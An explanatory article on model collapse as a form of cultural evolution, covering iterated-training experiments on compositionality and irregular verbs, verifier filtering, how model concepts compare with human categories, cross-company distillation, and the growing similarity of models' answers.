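Researchers who study how languages evolve are familiar with chains of learners that lose variety. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) connected this loss to AI model collapse in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a one-page letter to *Nature*. Some catalogues list the letter as *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024). Its other two authors are Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths, although some later work credits it to Shumailov and colleagues.

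According to a summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the letter attributes the damage to the trade-off between compression and expressivity. People who only learned an artificial language lost most of its words, while people who also had to communicate kept more of them. Models that train on each other's text resemble the first group, because they learn without having to communicate. If the analogy holds, developers could prevent collapse by adding a substitute for communication, such as a filter that keeps only text containing the information a reader needs.

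*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, May 2026) tested this with two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each chain started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 new passages from short prompts, and the next model trained on them. Every generation started from the same base model, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next. The researchers ran each version five times.

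They compared three ways of handling the text between generations:

- **No filter.** The next model trained on all of it.
- **Random filter.** The next model trained on a random 70%.
- **Task-based filter.** A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether it could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning. The next model trained on the top 70%.

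To measure compositionality, they adapted topographic similarity to whole sentences. The score is high when sentences with similar meanings tend to share a sentence pattern. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The chef handed a plate to the waiter" describe the same kind of event and follow the same pattern.

With LLaMA-2 and no filter, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test of interpreting new combinations of familiar words rose and fell in the same pattern, from 34% to 39% and then to 21%. Final compositionality was 0.33 with the random filter, not significantly different from the result with no filter, and 0.48 with the task-based filter. Mistral's results were similar.

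### Rare constructions and irregular verbs

Guo, Wu and Yiu also followed 50 grammatical constructions, using entropy to measure how much variety remained. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of their variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The researchers' software recognised rare constructions less reliably, but correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%.

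Inverted quotations ("'Stop,' said Mary"), rhetorical questions, and pairs such as "the more, the merrier" were among the first to disappear. Sentences that emphasise one part, like "It was John who left", had disappeared by about the fourth generation. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end.

The researchers suggest that language models are better at grammatical form than at fitting language to a situation, so constructions that depend on context disappear first. But those constructions also tend to be rare, and frequency alone correlates strongly with survival (0.73). The results don't separate the two explanations, and the example with 1,000 words predicts the effect of frequency without reference to context.

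Verbs became more regular. Among 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. It also rose in German, from 48% to 70%, and in Turkish, from 71% to 91%. Rare verbs changed first. Models were writing *wringed* by the third generation but mostly kept *went* until the tenth, when *goed* began to appear. The appearance of *goed* is surprising because every generation started again from a base model whose training data included *went* many times.

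Chance alone would not push verbs toward regular forms in all three languages, so this shift is better evidence of a bias than the loss of rare constructions is. The order also matches the simulated languages of Dowman and colleagues, in which frequent meanings were more likely to stay irregular.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also compare how irregular forms disappear in the models with a curve from earlier work on people. They report a fit of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but according to the caption of their graph, this number measures how well a straight line fits the models' results on a logarithmic scale. The slopes are the more direct comparison and are close, at −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people.

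### Does the rise and fall support the theory?

Guo, Wu and Yiu consider the rise and fall in compositionality their most important result. They argue that ordinary model collapse would only make text worse, while a chain of learners under pressure to compress would first become more systematic and then lose its distinctions.

Other theories also predict an early improvement. In the chains of linear models that Wu, Yang and Sun studied, noise faded faster than the signal, so error fell before it rose. The early rise in compositionality could likewise come from removing inconsistencies in the original text.

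To rule this out, Guo, Wu and Yiu started other chains with 50,000 artificial passages that followed completely regular grammar. Compositionality began at 0.52, rose to 0.54 by the third generation and ended at 0.33. They take the rise as proof that something besides noise removal raises compositionality. But the rise is only a third as large as the one with ordinary text, and no larger than the differences between runs, since the final scores of the five unfiltered runs ranged from 0.29 to 0.33. Noise removal could therefore still explain most of the original rise.

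The results at the end of the chains support the theory better. Chains with ordinary text and chains with regular text finished at nearly the same compositionality, and the five runs of the same experiment became more alike over time. If models were losing words and constructions purely by chance, different runs would lose different ones and become less alike. The convergence suggests that some shared influence was changing them in the same way.

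That shared influence may include more than how the models learn. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8, excluding the least likely words, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each step. These settings favoured common wording in every generation. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 made the changes larger, with a final compositionality of 0.24, while raising it to 1 made them smaller, with a final compositionality of 0.37. The experiment only partly separates the effect of how a model writes from the effect of how the next one learns.

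### Structure that is not quite human

The task-based filter clearly preserved something. Comparing the results with Guo, Wu and Yiu's averages for three collections of human writing can show whether the filter kept the text human-like.

| LLaMA-2 | Human writing | Starting text | No filter | Random filter | Task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
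| Share of regular verb forms in English | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Different words in use | 31,204 | 28,412 | 14,209 | – | 22,847 |
| Zipf exponent | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The filtered text was closer to human writing than the unfiltered text on all four measures. But its verbs and sentence patterns were still more regular than those in human writing, and it used fewer words. The filter slowed the regularisation of verbs but did not stop it. It also raised the text's compositionality above the human level. Human language contains many exceptions, so text can be too systematic to resemble it.

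The last row of the table gives the *Zipf exponent*, which measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret its decrease as a narrowing of vocabulary, but a lower exponent by itself means that frequencies are more even. At 1.07, the most common word appears about 138 times as often as the hundredth, and at 0.82 only about 44 times as often. The number of different words in the unfiltered text fell by half, which is much better evidence of narrowing. In the chains of people who copied sequences of coloured lights, by contrast, frequencies became less even and more like those of human language.

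It is also unclear whether the filter stabilised the text. With the filter, compositionality peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and slipped to 0.48 by the tenth. At a temperature of 0.5, it ended at only 0.39. Longer chains would show whether the filter prevents the fall or only delays it.

Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Newer models might lose less in each generation, but this experiment cannot show whether they would.

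### Is the filter a form of communication?

Guo, Wu and Yiu treat their filter as a stand-in for communication because it favours passages that give a reader usable information. They acknowledge that it only scores finished text, whereas a conversation partner can misunderstand, ask questions and adapt.

A simpler explanation is that removing incoherent passages might preserve sentence structure, even if the filter has nothing to do with communication. The random filter rules out an effect of having less text, but not an effect of having better text. A fairer test would add a filter that selects passages for fluency, regardless of whether a reader can use them.

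The filter also gives the chain outside information, because the scoring model was trained on human text and is larger than the models in the chain. Its larger size doesn't seem essential. When the researchers instead used Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family that is smaller than those in the chain, final compositionality was almost the same, at 0.47. But Flan-T5-XL was also trained on human text, so the chain was not closed in either case.

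Research on *verification*, the use of a person, program or model to select generated data for training, helps to explain why such a filter works. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network to solve a problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% in 20% of cases. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19%, so the network couldn't reliably pick out its own good answers.

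They also worked out how good a verifier has to be. Suppose it keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. In an idealised problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, a student learns the right rule as long as the share of wrong answers before filtering is below

$$\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones works until 75% of the answers are wrong, because up to that point most of the answers it keeps are correct. A random filter keeps correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so the limit is 50%, the same as with no filter. This agrees with what Guo, Wu and Yiu found when they discarded passages at random.

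A more capable model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues trained a model on news summaries written by Llama 2, and the model did better when Llama 2 had selected the summaries than when the stronger Llama 3 had.

### Where a verifier leads the chain

A verifier's mistakes matter more over many generations. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, a chain converges to the verifier's estimate if the amount of verified data keeps growing, regardless of the original data. A stricter verifier makes the chain converge faster but doesn't change where it ends.

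Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. To someone who stopped after two rounds, verification would seem to be bringing the model steadily closer to the true value.

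Yi and colleagues also tested this on a network that generates handwritten digits, starting with 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own verified images, the network had an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a network trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had itself learned from 60,000 real images, so most of the improvement came indirectly from human handwriting. With weaker verifiers, the network stopped improving early or got worse. Even the strong verifier reduced variety by rejecting too many of the unusual digits that were hard for the network to generate.

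In another experiment, the verifier kept the generated news summaries that best matched human-written ones. The summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while summaries from an unfiltered chain hardly changed. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which a verified selection of generated data was more useful for training than the full set of human-written data. These gains are on particular tasks, and a model can improve at a task without its concepts becoming more like people's.

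A chain with a verifier can therefore end at the verifier's beliefs instead of the learners' prior. Developers can use this to bring human concepts back into a chain whose models lack them, but only if the verifier has those concepts and checks for them. In Ren and colleagues' prompt chains, a bias that the checks didn't cover still grew.

Text can also pass a check for truth without communicating what a reader needs. Suppose a chain of models writes captions for photographs, and a verifier rejects the false ones. "A dog" is true of both a husky and a pug, so the models could lose the names of both breeds and still pass every check. A listener who had to pick out the husky from several dogs would notice the loss. The question-answering part of Guo, Wu and Yiu's filter comes closest to such a listener, but it tests whether a reader can recover what a passage says, so a passage that never mentions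 the breed can still pass.

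## What released models show

A chain of language models usually starts with one that learned mainly from human text. If that model groups things differently from people, its students learn from its categories rather than from human ones. Released models can show how large this initial difference is. They also give some idea of how common real chains are and whether models are becoming more alike.

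### How close current models are to people

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people which things belong to categories such as birds or furniture, and how typical each one is. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines the data from three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compares them with more than 40 language models.

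A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Shani and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the items' embeddings into as many compact groups as people have categories. They then measured how well the groups agreed with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged about 0.45 before they processed any context and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

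The models did much worse on typicality. People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins, so in a model that matched their judgments, the embedding for "robin" would be closer to "bird" than the embedding for "penguin" would. For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping on a trade-off like the Information Bottleneck:

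$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \times \text{spread}.$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is complexity, with items $X$ in place of meanings and their categories $C$ in place of words. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better, and with $\beta = 1$ the models' groupings always score lower than the human ones. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly.

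This comparison favours the models, because it measures spread in their own embeddings and the algorithm picks groups that keep that spread small. Suppose a model places "robin" at 0 on a line, "sparrow" at 1, "penguin" at 5 and "seal" at 6. Grouping the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the seal takes 1 bit and has a spread of 0.25, for a score of 1.25. Grouping the three birds together takes 0.81 bits, but the spread is 3.5, for a score of 4.31. The human grouping scores worse because this model puts penguins next to seals. Zaslavsky and colleagues instead scored colour names with a measure of similarity based on human perception, and human categories came close to the limit.

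Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a closer match in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, it was right 89% of the time. With 72 examples, the similarities between its internal representations of concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for a standard set of word embeddings. On the THINGS collection, the same model predicted 52% of people's odd-one-out choices, well short of the limit of about 67%.

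*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. For each concept, the researchers identified the neurons whose activity distinguished sentences about it from other sentences. The more of these neurons two concepts shared, the more similar people judged them to be, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 in three sizes of the Pythia model. People's judgments correlate with one another at 0.84. With word embeddings from the same models, the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

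An embedding of a single word lacks the context that usually makes its meaning clear, while Fedzechkina and colleagues used 400 sentences per concept. The human tasks also differ, since people can agree that a penguin is a bird and still rate it a poor example. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap with figures of speech. Models' judgments were fairly close to people's when compared directly, but the pattern of similarities between sentences matched much less closely.

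### Knowing when a rule applies

A student that learns from text depends on what its teacher writes, which internal measures don't capture directly. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) came closer by measuring the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. It used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast", and scored how likely each of ten Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models was to continue with the feature, relative to that model's most likely next word.

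| Expected result for "fast" | Share of cases in which models showed it |
|---|---|
| At least about as likely after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are" | 71% in the smallest Pythia model, 96% in one of the larger ones |
| More likely after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are" | 82% in the smallest, 51% in the same larger one |
| More likely after "Red airplanes are" than after "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45–58% across all models |
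| More likely after "Airplanes with broken engines are" than after "Slow airplanes are" | 10–24% across all models |

Guessing would give about 50%. The improvement in the first row and the decline in the second may have the same cause. If larger models have memorised "airplanes are fast", they will score the plain statement higher than any version with added detail, whether or not the detail matters. The last row is far below chance, perhaps because opposites such as "slow" and "fast" often appear near each other in text.

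To find out how training text affects this, Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on children's stories that mentioned two invented categories, one of which was "pezzdens", which are fast. Models that saw only plain statements of the rule passed the first test 90% of the time but the second only 3% of the time. Models that saw the rule only in contexts that strengthened or weakened it passed the first 35% of the time and the second 62%. Models trained on a mixture of all kinds of sentences did best overall, but at 51% they were only slightly better than most of the others.

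This suggests that a chain could make concepts more rigid without losing any categories. If a model writes "airplanes are fast" more often than people do and mentions broken engines less often, its student would learn the rule but not its exceptions. Mun and colleagues did not test text from successive models, so this remains a prediction.

### Who trains on whose outputs

Some developers have trained one released model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its chat model V3-0324 partly on the outputs of a related reasoning model, according to release documentation cited in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). DeepSeek later produced V3.2 by further training the same base model.

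In other cases, one company's model is trained on the output of another company's models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published by AsiaOne (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

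In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They say that Z.ai alone extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies object to how the companies got access, for instance through fraudulent accounts. They accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

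China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence doesn't establish how much of any company's training data came from American models.

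Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

A model can also learn from other models by accident, because developers train on web pages and some of those pages contain AI-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. They used two programs to detect machine-written text, and estimated the programs' errors partly from pages that predate 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

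Machine-written text was most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses, where 27.5% of pages contained some. On the most central sites, 11.6% did. A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less of it. These figures don't show how much of a model's training text is machine-written, because they are shares of pages rather than words and include human writing that a model only revised.

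### How practice differs from laboratory chains

Commercial development differs from the experimental chains in several ways, most of which bring in outside information:

- Developers keep human data, so their chains are closer to those in which data accumulate. By this estimate, about three-quarters of web pages still contain no machine-written text.
- They filter outputs before training on them, as Alibaba's researchers did. The result then depends partly on what the filter checks.
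- They mix teachers. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. Several teachers can slow the loss of variation, as in the experiment with plural markers, but they help less if they all make the same errors.
- They use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some test, such as code that runs. This can correct mistakes that every teacher shares. It is less independent when another model decides the reward, and Parikh cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which models that judge answers preferred the most common ones.
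- Their students often start with a lot of knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B had already learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw any of o1's answers.

### Are models becoming alike?

Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 simple requests, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered each request up to eight times. *Oak* made up 95% of the trees named, and *hammer* 95% of the tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time.

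The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them with earlier data on the first example that came to people's minds. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named an oak first. *Orange* was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is imperfect because the people were all American undergraduates from around 2004 and listed as many examples as they could.

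In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' most frequent answers were also given by at least one person, but the models' answers covered a narrower range than people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found something similar when three models and 100 people gave the first word that another word brought to mind. The models' responses were less varied than people's, but the models with the least varied responses tended to give the associations most typical of people. A chain that started from such a model would begin with typical human examples but without many of the less common ones.

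Models also make similar mistakes. On one set of test questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier studies of human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who say 50% to everything will both be too low on events that happen and too high on those that don't. Comparing people and models on the same questions would be fairer.

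It is less clear whether the similarity is growing. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the answers of all the others. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. In the Gemini series, the score fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, and scores in the GPT, Grok and Qwen series also fell. Claude models' scores fell from 2.29 to 1.00, then rose to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. After Parikh separated small models from large ones, there was no significant trend across the six main series.

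DeepSeek's models come closest here to a documented chain, and they did not become steadily more conventional either. V3-0324, which learned from the reasoning model, scored 1.61 bits. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third highest of all the models, mostly because its answers varied more between attempts.

### What could explain the similarity

Distillation could make models alike, since students of the same teacher tend to represent things in similar ways. In Parikh's data, models from the same family shared rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. None of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out individually, but 96 questions may be too few to detect such a link. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 once the influence of extreme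 values was limited, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. This points to causes that affect all the models, such as similar training text or misleading questions.

Shared human text probably explains some of the similarity. Parikh compared the probabilities that open models gave, before any fine-tuning, to the most common answers of the 105 models. The open models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone does not account for the favourites, since *potato* is a more common word than *carrot* but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

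Similar training also contributes. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the overall favourite answer 23% of the time before fine-tuning, 54% after training on example answers, and 57% after the later stages, which included reinforcement learning. It never answered *serendipity* before fine-tuning, but did 14% of the time after the first stage. The word was rare in the fine-tuning data, but in one part of the data, an artificial tool that supplied random words returned it more often than any other word.

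This example suggests that the three explanations overlap. Example answers for fine-tuning can come from another model, so what looks like similar training may include distillation. The web pages that developers share as training data also contain more and more machine-written text. Greater accuracy could have its own effect, because the questions two good models still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer.

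Observation alone cannot separate these causes, because released models differ in data, teachers and training all at once. An experiment could separate them by fine-tuning copies of one base model on the same questions, with answers from people for some copies and from another model for the rest. Repeating this for several generations and comparing each model's categories with people's would show how much of the change comes from learning from other models.
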